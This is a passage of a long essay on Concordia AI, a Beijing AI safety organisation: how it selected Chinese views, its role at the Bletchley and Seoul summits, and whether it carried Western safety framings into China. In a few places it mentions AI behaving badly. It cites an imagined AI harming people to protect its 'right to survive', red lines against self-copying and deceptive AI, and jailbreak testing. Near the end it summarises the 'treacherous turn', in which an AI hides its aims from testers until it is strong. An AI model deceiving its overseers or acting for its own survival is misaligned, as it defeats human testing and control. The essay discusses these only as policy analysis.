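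Outsiders' findings are a limited check, because outsiders often select in the same way. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by leading figures in the two countries. They began their Chinese search with the term for AGI, then added words such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found scientists at Peking University warning that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. They also found Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known as the father of China's internet firewall, imagining AI systems that harmed people to defend their own "right to survive". These statements confirm that senior people with no obvious tie to Concordia had such fears, in Fang's case as early as 2020.

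Wasil and Durgin's collection can't confirm how common the fears were, because they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They said they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely such risks were. They also used existing English translations where they found them, so other translators' choices may have shaped the collection. Still, they claimed only that "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars worried about existential risk, while officials worried about AI producing "unhealthy" or "illegal" information.

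Logogram also picked three of the most vocal scientists, but followed each of them at length, and the result is less tidy. One was Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of the field in China who is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about the unreliability of existing neural networks, so anyone searching for "loss of control" would wrongly group him with Zeng. His main examples of danger were biased algorithms and deepfakes, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Translating only his remark about losing control would have misled English readers, which is a good argument for the full translations on Concordia's website.

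CSIS, a think tank in Washington, made its own selection of four translated Chinese documents on the risks of large models. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who had also contributed to Concordia's translation of the draft law, comments in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* that the documents show a very common approach among experts close to the state, who study a new technology's features and then diagnose both its benefits and its risks. If most such writing covers both, a publication about risk will tend to quote the passages on risk, and its readers will underestimate how keen the same experts are on the benefits.

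Singer and colleagues give the best independent overall account, because they had to explain what the Chinese government did. They describe a small group of concerned scientists who attended international meetings and signed international statements, and so helped make AI safety a possible policy priority, though one second to economic growth. By this account, Concordia's 2023 report gets the direction of change right, but its summary says much more about the concerned experts than about how little their concern counted compared with growth.

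Its later work corrected some of this. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote in 2024 that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety/security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". When the premier visited BAAI that spring, the only reference to safety they could find in the public record was on a presentation slide. In late 2025, after a large internet conference in China whose official accounts barely mentioned AI, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that frontier risk was still being discussed there mainly by experts, "not yet by top political leadership".

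Concordia could have reduced the selection problem by starting from a fixed group, such as every member of the science ministry's expert committee, and recording what each had said about AI, even if they had never mentioned extreme risk. Its database of Chinese safety papers comes closest to this approach. But it contains only safety papers, so it can show that their number is rising but not whether they are a growing share of Chinese AI research.

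### Who read it

By May 2024 the newsletter had more than 700 subscribers, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse, who said these readers worked for AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the press. If that description is right, the circulation is quite good for a specialist briefing, though tiny for a newsletter. Concordia's staff also briefed more than a dozen organisations on the 2023 report, including the Brookings Institution, CSIS, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, and Tse shared copies at the Bletchley summit. All these figures and claims come from Concordia itself.

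Jeffrey Ding, who had been translating Chinese writing on AI for years, marked the newsletter's first issue as a "must-read" and the draft law as a "should-read" in ChinAI's *GPT Medicine Beyond Imagination*, and said that he had learned a lot from the newsletter. He particularly liked the paper on testing Chinese models. His experience makes this praise better evidence of quality than a subscriber count. Ng later based a talk, *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), on the 2024 edition and gave it at an event run by FAR.AI, an American safety research group.

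The press made more limited use of Concordia's work. Concordia says that Politico and Sixth Tone covered the 2023 report. Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, relied on Concordia's work for its account of local government policies and for the finding that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. It quoted Ng several times, but its reporter also spoke to Ding and to the researcher Fu Jie. Fu's trouble finding money for safety work supported Concordia's finding about state investment.

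Not every repetition was a confirmation of this kind. Three items in the fourth issue of the newsletter drew on pages of the October report, as Concordia AI acknowledged in the footnotes. A think-tank analyst who read the newsletter, attended a briefing and then saw an article based on the report could have concluded that several sources agreed, when all the information came from the same few people in Beijing.

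The scholars released a second version of the draft law in April 2024. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that the first version had attracted "significant interest" in China and abroad, and that the new one would appear in English, French and Spanish.

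## At the Bletchley Park summit

Three days after the Boao session, Brian Tse was at Bletchley Park for the British government's first AI Safety Summit, held on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), last updated the day before the opening, lists Concordia AI as a confirmed attendee under "Academia and civil society".

The list is the best outside evidence of Concordia's place at the summit, but it names organisations rather than people and shows only which ones had agreed to come. When Andrew Western, a Labour MP, asked for the names, the government replied that it was still following data-protection procedures and would publish a more detailed list later, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024). Concordia is the source for Tse's own attendance. There is no reason to doubt its account, since other delegates could easily have exposed a false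 claim.

The invitation to China was controversial. Former prime minister Liz Truss urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider it, but he insisted that a serious AI strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. In October, before the summit, Chinese and Western scientists had met at Ditchley Park and jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

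### The Chinese attendees

Five of the 120 entries on the British list are Chinese.

| Attendee | Category on the British list | Known activity at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, represented by Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui | Governments | Wu spoke at the opening plenary, and China joined the Declaration |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Academia and civil society | Zeng Yi chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI |
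| Concordia AI, represented by Brian Tse | Academia and civil society | Tse shared Concordia's report with other attendees |
| Alibaba | Companies | Attended, according to Concordia |
| Tencent | Companies | Attended, according to Concordia |

Concordia AI described the last four as "non-governmental" in its newsletter, a loose description of the Academy, which is a state institution. Concordia was therefore the only Chinese organisation on the list that was neither part of the state nor a large company. BAAI, Tsinghua, Peking University and Baidu, which mattered far more than Concordia to the development of AI in China, are not on the list. Britain may have invited some of them, because the list covers only those that accepted.

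Wu had the most prominent role. By Concordia's account, he called for better management of technological risks, human control of AI, and a greater say for developing countries in its governance. He also offered more dialogue on AI safety. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also emphasised cooperation.

Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, gives a less harmonious account. Bill Drexel, a researcher at an American military think tank, told *Time* magazine that Wu had defended the open release of AI models, which some people in the West were beginning to oppose. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel thought this referred to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. Concordia's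 newsletter left out both of Wu's points, which were the parts of the speech most likely to cause an argument with the United States.

Even Wu's movements are a little hard to follow. The Japan Times (2023) reported that, according to his ministry, he attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants in that meeting, and China was not in the group photograph. Since it took a statement from his ministry to establish that a vice minister attended, it is not surprising that much less is known about the head of Concordia AI, a small social enterprise.

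### What a civil society seat allowed

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes plans for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the actual attendance at about 150. With 120 governments and organisations on the list, most can have sent only one person, and Tse was probably Concordia's only delegate.

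According to the British government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day began with speeches from governments and from Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Delegates then split up among four roundtables on the risks of frontier AI, which covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society from wider use. They split up again for four more on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. If the four roundtables in each set ran at the same time, as the programme suggests, each delegate could have taken part in at most two.

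These roundtables mixed ministers, company executives and researchers. Four of the eight chairs came from organisations in Concordia's category: Zeng, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The other four were ministers or government officials. Civil society delegates could therefore take part in the discussions. At the roundtable on loss of control, for example, participants considered whether governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development while safety research continued.

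On the second day, Sunak brought together a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts separately. The government says that civil society representatives joined the discussions with leaders and developers, but it doesn't name them. Several governments and companies agreed that day that states should test the next generation of models before release. A civil society delegate might have influenced that discussion but could not have made commitments for a government or developer.

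Only countries and the European Union were parties to the Declaration, although its text gives civil society and academia a role in making AI safe. Tse had no authority to negotiate for China or to accept wording on its behalf. He could only try to persuade those who did, and probably not about the Declaration itself, because diplomats usually settle such texts before the delegates arrive. His lack of authority also gave him some freedom, since he could discuss an idea with an American official without committing anyone to it, while a vice minister has to keep to his government's positions.

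### What Tse did there

Zhou, Ng and Tse write in their 2024 report that Tse shared the first edition of *State of AI Safety in China* with other attendees, which is the only thing he is known to have done at the summit besides attend. They don't say who received it or how many copies he gave out. The first edition was new to most attendees, and few can have read such a long report during a busy two-day meeting, so its main use at Bletchley may have been to start conversations.

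Neither the government nor Concordia says in its accounts which roundtables Tse joined or whether he spoke. The government's summaries of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), consist of points that officials discussed with the chairs, and name only the chairs. They are not enough to connect Tse with the science roundtable's call for "geographical and linguistic inclusion", because anyone at the table could have made it and he may have been in another room.

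In its early November newsletter, Concordia promised a follow-up article with more insights about the summit. The next issue, later that month, did not include one, though it recommended Henshall's article. Henshall quotes four researchers on China's participation, all at American or British institutions, and does not mention Concordia. Concordia and Henshall both missed an opportunity, because an account by a Chinese attendee from outside government would have been unusual and useful.

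### Why Concordia received an invitation

The British government gave only general reasons for its choice of participants. In its introduction to the summit, it promised a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". Later that November, answering for the government in the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Saqib Bhatti said that the civil society groups at the summit had an important stake in the safe development of frontier AI. Concordia fitted both descriptions, but so did many organisations that did not attend.

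Security was another consideration. Before the summit, an MP asked whether the government had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company. According to UK Parliament records, the government did not say whether it had, but said it had considered national security when choosing partners and invitees. Officials presumably did so for Concordia too and found no reason to exclude it. That would explain only why Concordia was not ruled out, not what they hoped Tse would contribute.

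The summit's subject may explain more about why Concordia was invited. The organisers focused on misuse and loss of control, and left issues such as bias and job losses mainly to other international meetings. Zhou, Ng and Tse later wrote that Concordia shared this focus. An official looking for a Chinese participant from outside government who had published work on those dangers and could discuss them in English would have had few candidates.

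Tse also had ties to three organisations on the attendance list: GovAI, the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute. Any of them could have recommended him, though there is no evidence that one did. The October report is a less likely explanation for the invitation, because the government began formal discussions with countries and AI organisations in early September and had probably settled most of the guest list by the time the report came out.

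### The Seoul summit

Much more is known about Tse's part in the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Concordia AI says it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine under that heading. The difference may be due to classification, since the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi was listed under academia and civil society for Bletchley but among the companies for Seoul.

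Either number made this a much more select group than the 46 at Bletchley. Only six of the 46 were in the same category again, and two of those, Concordia and the Academy, were Chinese. Tencent was also on the Seoul list, but Alibaba was not. So the hosts, or at least the British ones, seem to have found Concordia worth inviting back, whatever Tse had done at Bletchley. Concordia also took part in the later French summit, according to its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

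Tse spoke on May 22 in the ministers' session. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), national AI safety institutes would present their work in the first part, and participants would discuss the interim version of an international scientific report on advanced AI. The countries at Bletchley had backed the creation of that report, led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was in its writing group.

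Concordia published a lightly edited transcript of Tse's remarks. He argued that governments should apply the precautionary principle because the future of AI was so uncertain and the stakes so high. He urged them to agree on red lines, meaning risks that the world would not tolerate. He pointed to possible red lines in the Bletchley Declaration's concerns about disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and in the five that scientists had agreed on at a recent meeting in Beijing. Those five included AI that deceives people and AI that copies itself without human approval. He also asked for the scientific report to cover the misuse of AI in chemistry and other dangerous sciences as well as biology.

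Tse next called for an international network of testers in all the main centres of frontier AI development, so that a model approaching a red line anywhere would set off a warning. If a model crossed a set threshold, governments would follow protocols they had agreed in advance. These might require more safety research, assurances from the developer, and human oversight until the system had been shown to be safe. He also asked for special support to help poorer countries withstand risks that spread across borders.

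In 2019 he had not said how to define a forbidden use of AI or how to check that countries were refraining from it. He now proposed red lines for the first problem and shared testing for the second. He still did not say who would decide that a model had crossed a line, or what would happen if its home government disagreed. Those questions are probably the hardest, since a protocol is most needed when a country has a strong reason to ignore it.

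Tse cited China as evidence that such a network was feasible. He said that a major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories there were already testing for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training). Concordia identified them in a note as the think tank that leads the industry alliance, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI. The Shanghai laboratory's test is a good example because it covers biological and chemical harms as well as cyberattacks. The think tank's test is probably the alliance's benchmark, which mostly tested content and data security. If so, it is a weaker example.

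He added that several academic laboratories were evaluating models' autonomy and their possible misuse in science. Concordia's note cites two papers as examples, one by Microsoft Research Asia with a Chinese and a Singaporean university, and the other by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Yale and three other Western institutions. The papers suggest that researchers in China could work with foreigners on such tests, but they are weaker evidence that China had its own testing system.

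The Chinese government also took part in the Seoul summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, it was invited only to the ministerial meeting, not to the leaders' session the day before. But China is not among the 27 countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which the ministers issued on the day Tse spoke.

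## Did it represent Chinese views?

When Tse addressed the ministers in Seoul, he introduced himself as the chief executive of a Beijing-based social enterprise, and Concordia AI presented the speech as "his views". He didn't claim to speak for China. But foreign officials met few Chinese people outside government who worked on frontier risk, so they could easily have seen him as a representative of Chinese opinion.

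An organisation can represent people in three ways, and it can do any one of them well and the others badly. It can have a mandate to speak for them, as an ambassador has from her government to speak for her country. It can hold opinions typical of theirs, as a voter in a focus group may do for other voters, although nobody appointed her. Or it can describe their opinions accurately, as a foreign correspondent can even if she disagrees with them.

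### Mandate

Concordia had no mandate from any of the groups whose views it reported. The Chinese government sent its own vice minister to Bletchley, and Concordia describes itself as independent of the state. The Chinese public has never had a way to give anyone such a mandate. Senior scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi signed international statements in their own names and didn't need a spokesman. Companies paid Concordia to advise them, not to speak for them. Its post in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance came closest to a representative role, since the alliance's safety committee passes industry's views to policymakers. But Concordia was one of several expert advisers there, and the committee's audience was in Beijing.

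A group of Chinese institutions later launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in international conversations about AI, and that it showed few signs of doing domestic work such as testing models. It brings together universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed laboratories such as BAAI, and research groups under the industry ministry, whereas Concordia is none of these. CnAISDA's leaders claimed to have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues believed them but couldn't establish the exact relationship.

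Until then, foreigners who wanted to discuss frontier risk with China outside ordinary diplomacy had no designated partner. In the second half of 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and some put up websites presenting themselves as one. A small organisation with fluent English and good contacts could therefore look more official than it was, even if it did nothing to encourage the mistake.

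### Whose opinions it shared

Concordia assumes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including by escaping human control, and that governments and developers should act early to prevent it. Some of China's most eminent scientists agree. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

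It is less clear how many of their colleagues agree. In their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse described the Chinese experts who had agreed on red lines with foreign scientists as a "small but influential" group. Concordia's views were typical of that group. It was probably more worried than the average Chinese AI researcher, though no good survey shows by how much.

Companies were further from Concordia's position. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed voluntary international commitments on frontier safety, but the Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that the start-up Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to have signed. This is imperfect evidence of indifference, because a Chinese company might have political reasons to avoid a list full of American competitors. But the companies' publications about their own models also suggest indifference. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that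 DeepSeek, in the technical paper for its V2 model, named alignment with human values as its ultimate objective but reported no tests against any safety benchmark. Zhipu's chief scientist said he was working on keeping very advanced AI aligned, but by May 2024 the company had published no research on it.

Commercial pressure helps explain this. Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher who spent 2022–23 in Beijing, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that engineers in places like Shenzhen were anxious and "trying very hard to catch up with the United States". Chinese companies were also in a price war at the time, cutting language model prices by 90 percent or more. Companies under these pressures have little money or time for dangers their customers haven't noticed.

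Some people in industry shared Concordia's concerns. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the red lines, though Li did so in a personal capacity. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the start-up 01.AI, wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or money for safety. Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20 percent of its technical staff on large models already worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported the claim but warned that they couldn't verify it.

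The government shares some of Concordia's vocabulary. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines for AI and about human control. But the leadership also has other priorities. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, both Li and President Xi met the company's founder. Singer and colleagues write that leaders were pushing at the time for AI to spread quickly through the economy and for China to make all of the technology itself, including chips.

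The public seems more hopeful than Concordia. In his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse cited a recent survey of Chinese students in which about 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm. He found this unsurprising and gave the example of his parents, born in Fujian province in the 1960s. Income per person in China has grown more than 140-fold in their lifetime. People who have lived through that may well expect the next technology to improve their lives too. The polls are poor, as Tse acknowledged, and some also record fears of extinction, so it's unclear how far Concordia's level of concern was from the public's.

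### How well it described them

Concordia's best claim to have represented Chinese views is that it described them accurately, even if its own opinions were unusual. Its staff read the original documents and lived among the people who wrote them. They could also ask leading scientists questions directly, because some of those scientists wrote papers with them or spoke at Concordia's events. A think tank in Washington can hire people who read Chinese, but it can't easily get that access. Outsiders could check much of Concordia's work because it linked to the originals and published its database of safety papers.

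Zhou, Ng and Tse's work on Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, shows how useful this could be. In November and December 2023, Gao wrote two articles for newspapers under the Party's propaganda department and the Central Party School, which trains officials. He mentioned the risk of AGI leading to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be controllable and aligned. Gao had given a presentation on AI to Xi and other top leaders in 2018. Zhu Song-Chun, whose Beijing institute works on AGI, raised the risk of losing control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body. Few foreign readers would have come across either man's remarks without help.

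Concordia also reported things that didn't suit its purposes, such as the DeepSeek paper's lack of safety tests. Its accuracy depended mostly on the available evidence, which was good on the government and scientists, limited on companies and poor on the public. Its choice of which experts to translate was a separate weakness.

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, who said he had never been to China, took from Tse that Chinese developers were less concerned with AGI timelines than American ones and more concerned with useful applications. He acknowledged that a hidden agenda was still possible, but concluded that Americans who use China to justify reckless plans should now carry the burden of proof. He also cited China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, which a country that prioritized reaching AGI above all else would presumably want. But China's drive for self-sufficiency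 could explain that refusal equally well.

Sihao Huang gave a different impression, saying that the Chinese government was "very much motivated by this notion of 'winning' the tech race". He and Tse could both be right, since a government can want to win in chips and industrial uses of AI without believing that AGI is near. But an American official who heard only Huang might be more worried about China, and more likely to ask for a larger budget, than one who heard only Tse.

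### Working in Beijing

Concordia says that no government funds it or is affiliated with it. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia takes part in national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies, and he said this policy work was one of the things that set it apart from similar groups abroad. An organisation can be financially independent and still need officials' goodwill. If Concordia lost that goodwill, it could lose its committee seats, its conference sessions and perhaps its ability to operate. Officials wouldn't have to give instructions, because staff in Beijing would know which subjects were risky, just as Tse and Todd knew in 2018 that a blacklisted group would struggle to recover.

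No public evidence shows an official editing or approving anything Concordia wrote, and no named critic is known to have accused it of serving the state. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that Jeffrey Ding recommended Concordia's 2023 report in his newsletter. Singer and colleagues mention Concordia once, as an organisation that began convening safety discussions in China. The doubts about its freedom to speak arise because it works in China, and would apply to any organisation there.

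One way to look for state influence is to examine what Concordia left out. Its summary of Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley omitted his defence of open models and his apparent complaint about American chip controls. Both were government positions, so a writer following the official line would have kept them. The omission fits better with Concordia's own bias, a wish to make cooperation look easy.

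Concordia's reports on frontier risk did not cover surveillance or military AI. Sihao Huang pointed out to Henshall in 2023 that China was doing leading research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, perhaps contrary to values that it endorsed in international agreements. Limiting the scope of the reports in this way is normal, but it was also convenient for an organisation in Beijing, and nobody outside Concordia can tell how much that influenced the decision.

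Concordia AI had some room to be critical. In one newsletter published between May and October 2026, it asked whether China could safely open-source its best models, a practice the government had encouraged. In another, it reported that its measures of frontier risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. None of the headlines from those months directly criticises China's leadership. Readers who want that kind of criticism need a second source, such as an analyst in London who could write it without worrying about the consequences.

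### Safety talk for foreign ears

A broader suspicion is that Chinese warnings about AI are a performance, which officials approve because it makes China look responsible or slows its rivals. Bill Drexel, an American think-tank researcher, raised something like this with Henshall in November 2023, though he was discussing a paper rather than Concordia. The paper, which Yao and other Chinese academics had published with Western colleagues on October 26, called for tighter regulation of advanced AI.

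The paper had surprised some observers, because such concerns were less common in China than in the West and Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions. Drexel said he "wouldn't be surprised" if the Chinese authors had cleared their plans with officials first. He was guessing, and he allowed that officials might have approved either because they were worried about advanced AI themselves or because joining the discussion would gain China time to develop its own. Even in the second case the scientists could have been sincere, since the officials' motives need not have been theirs.

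The suspicion that scientists were trying to impress foreigners seems weak, since Gao was writing for Party newspapers and Zhu was speaking to Chinese political delegates. It is stronger for the government. Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and the association was designed to engage with foreign counterparts. Concordia wrote its English publications for foreign readers, but it also presented the same risks to Chinese audiences at forums and lectures in China.

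### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Tse made his boldest claim about Chinese views in "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.," a 2025 article in *Time*. Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reproduces its opening. Tse rejected as wrong and dangerous the argument that America needn't care about safety because China doesn't. He cited an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, where Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI. He also cited a national emergency plan that listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, mandatory safety assessments for generative AI, and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years combined.

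These facts refute the claim that China does nothing, but they are weaker evidence that its leaders share Concordia's worries. The emergency plan is the most relevant, because it groups AI with large-scale disasters. But the assessments focused mainly on politically sensitive content, and a product can break Chinese rules in many ways unrelated to catastrophe. Tse also wrote "AI safety" in the opening of his article, rather than the "safety/security" of Concordia's reports, and an American reader would probably have thought of loss of control.

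Tse also quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had said at Davos that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Tse reasonably took this to mean that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for progress, but it also means that they intend to make progress faster.

By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an appeal for Washington to help pace the AI race. Hajdari (2026) wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the grave risks of AI, in which he also described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman,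 Guo Jiakun, responded on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

Guo's remark seems to weaken Tse's argument, but it's unclear what he was calling fearmongering. Few Chinese officials would accept Amodei's account of the race, whatever they thought about the risks. The weekend before Guo spoke, China's minister of state security had published an essay warning of six principal dangers from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reports that the Chinese government was worried about AI but still didn't want to slow down.

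The events of September didn't prove Tse wrong, because he had not claimed in the opening of his article that China would slow down. But they show that a foreign policymaker could learn little from his headline. A government can take AI seriously as a danger to its own rule and still reject the remedy that some American researchers want. Public statements were an unreliable guide in both capitals. Three days after Guo's remark, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. By a week later, the two governments had held a dialogue on AI, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

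In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico story relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Tse and Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems.

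The visit shows that OpenAI thought Concordia worth listening to three years after Bletchley. The briefing's contents aren't public, so outsiders can't judge its accuracy. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia was well placed to answer the first question, at least for researchers. It could also describe what officials had said about a slowdown and what Chinese experts expected, but only China's leaders could answer that question reliably. An honest briefing would have had to include Guo's remark, the security minister's essay and the talks that followed them.

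## Did it carry Western framings into China?

In October 2026, Concordia's staff briefed OpenAI on Chinese views of AI risk. Much of the vocabulary for those views began in the West, and a critic could say that Concordia helped take it to China. On this account, Western authors made extinction risk, loss of control and alignment the priorities of AI safety, and these priorities entered Chinese debate through brokers like Concordia. Critics who argue this tend to add that the imported worries crowd out those Chinese people would have named for themselves, such as fraud, unemployment or the power of whoever owns the AI systems.

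The best evidence that Concordia carried Western framings into China is in its early work. Tse had a background in effective altruism, and all six named speakers in the 2022 alignment lectures worked in Britain or the United States.

Singer and colleagues make something like the first half of the claim, but approvingly. They think the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shows how "international-borne ideas about AI safety can naturally diffuse" between political systems. However, they are writing about Chinese AI safety in general, with one sentence on Concordia, and they also mention ideas "organically developing" in China, so they don't think everything came from abroad. Logogram, writing about Chinese scientists in general, finds that their ideas often "rhyme" with Western ones, but thinks people everywhere feel anxious when technology may transform their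 world. Johanna Costigan's remark about a faraway meteor comes closest to the complaint about priorities, but she was criticising the Western open letters. None of these writers makes the full claim about Concordia.

### Chosen or imported?

An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. If an advanced AI system can deceive its testers in San Francisco, it can do so in Hangzhou too. The Chinese Communist Party is also poorly placed to object to ideas just for being foreign, since its founding doctrine came from Marx and Engels. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a framing is a choice about which risks matter most, and focusing on a real risk can take attention from a more immediate one.

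A better reply is that Chinese scientists chose these ideas for themselves. Western arguments had reached Chinese readers by several routes that did not involve Concordia. The American institute now called MIRI hosts a Chinese translation of a 2006 paper by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk. The translation uses a name that the institute dropped in 2013, so it may well be older than Concordia. Another translator, Zhu Xiaohu, produced a Chinese version of Nick Bostrom's 2018 paper on technologies that could wreck civilisation. Twenty years after Yudkowsky's paper, MIRI collected warnings by Zeng Yi and other Chinese experts as "promising signals".

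Some Chinese readers rejected these arguments. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), a 2016 essay, reports Stuart Russell's suggestion that people should turn human values into code for machines, but disagrees with it. It argues that existing machines could get out of control only in the way that an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can, and warns instead that a few people might use technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity. Chinese intellectuals could evidently hear the argument that AI might escape human control and reject it, which suggests that Huang Tiejun and Zeng, who did not reject it, had judged it for themselves.

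Others developed the subject in their own terms. In August 2020 Wang Yanyu, who studies the history of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called AI risk a research field that urgently needed opening up. He treated strong AI as a major future danger and doubted that ethical codes or corporate self-regulation would contain it. One of his key terms, 致毁知识, roughly "knowledge that leads to destruction", partly overlaps with the subject of Bostrom's 2018 paper. Wang's institute funded the work under a project on the social risks of science and technology, and the work shows no sign of a connection to Concordia.

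### The 2021 article on AGI risk

The hardest case is the June 2021 article by Huang, Gao Wen and colleagues, because senior Chinese scientists put their names to an argument that comes largely from an Oxford philosopher. It appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with Liu Yuqing as the first of seven authors and Huang and Gao as the last two.

The academy funded the work through a project on developing AI that would be 安全 (safe/secure) and 自主可控 (under independent control). The second phrase usually refers to freedom from foreign technology. The project number dates from 2019, before any known activity by Concordia, so an official body was already funding research on AI safety/security. That body was probably thinking more about China's control of the technology than about machines escaping their operators, which is the subject of the article.

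Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, start from the idea that AGI would obey people at first and then increasingly make its own decisions. The critical point comes when machines can design better machines. After that, nobody can guarantee the algorithms, because people no longer write them. Testing an early version wouldn't help much either, since a clever system could behave one way while it was weak and another once it was strong. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". Developers would therefore have to choose the system's motives in advance, and the article takes four ways of doing so from his book *Superintelligence*:

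- Direct specification means writing down the rules or the goal. A system that has the goal of making people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles.
- Domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions, so that it limits its own behaviour.
- Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are acceptable and making it more intelligent. Its motives might not survive the change.
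- Indirect normativity means specifying a process by which the system works out the right standards for itself.

The paper concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves, would by default be catastrophic, and that humanity should design a controlled one. It also calls for AGI that serves people passively and does not learn on its own initiative. This is odd, because the paper recommends building AGI on meta-learning, which means learning how to learn.

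The references show where each part of the argument came from.

| Part of the argument | Source in the references |
|---|---|
| Whether scientists should pursue strong AI at all | Zhou Zhihua (against) and Huang (in favour), in consecutive issues of a Chinese computing journal in 2018 |
| Machine abilities as a rising sea that covers one human skill after another | Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which took the image from the roboticist Hans Moravec |
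| The treacherous turn and the four ways to choose motives | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
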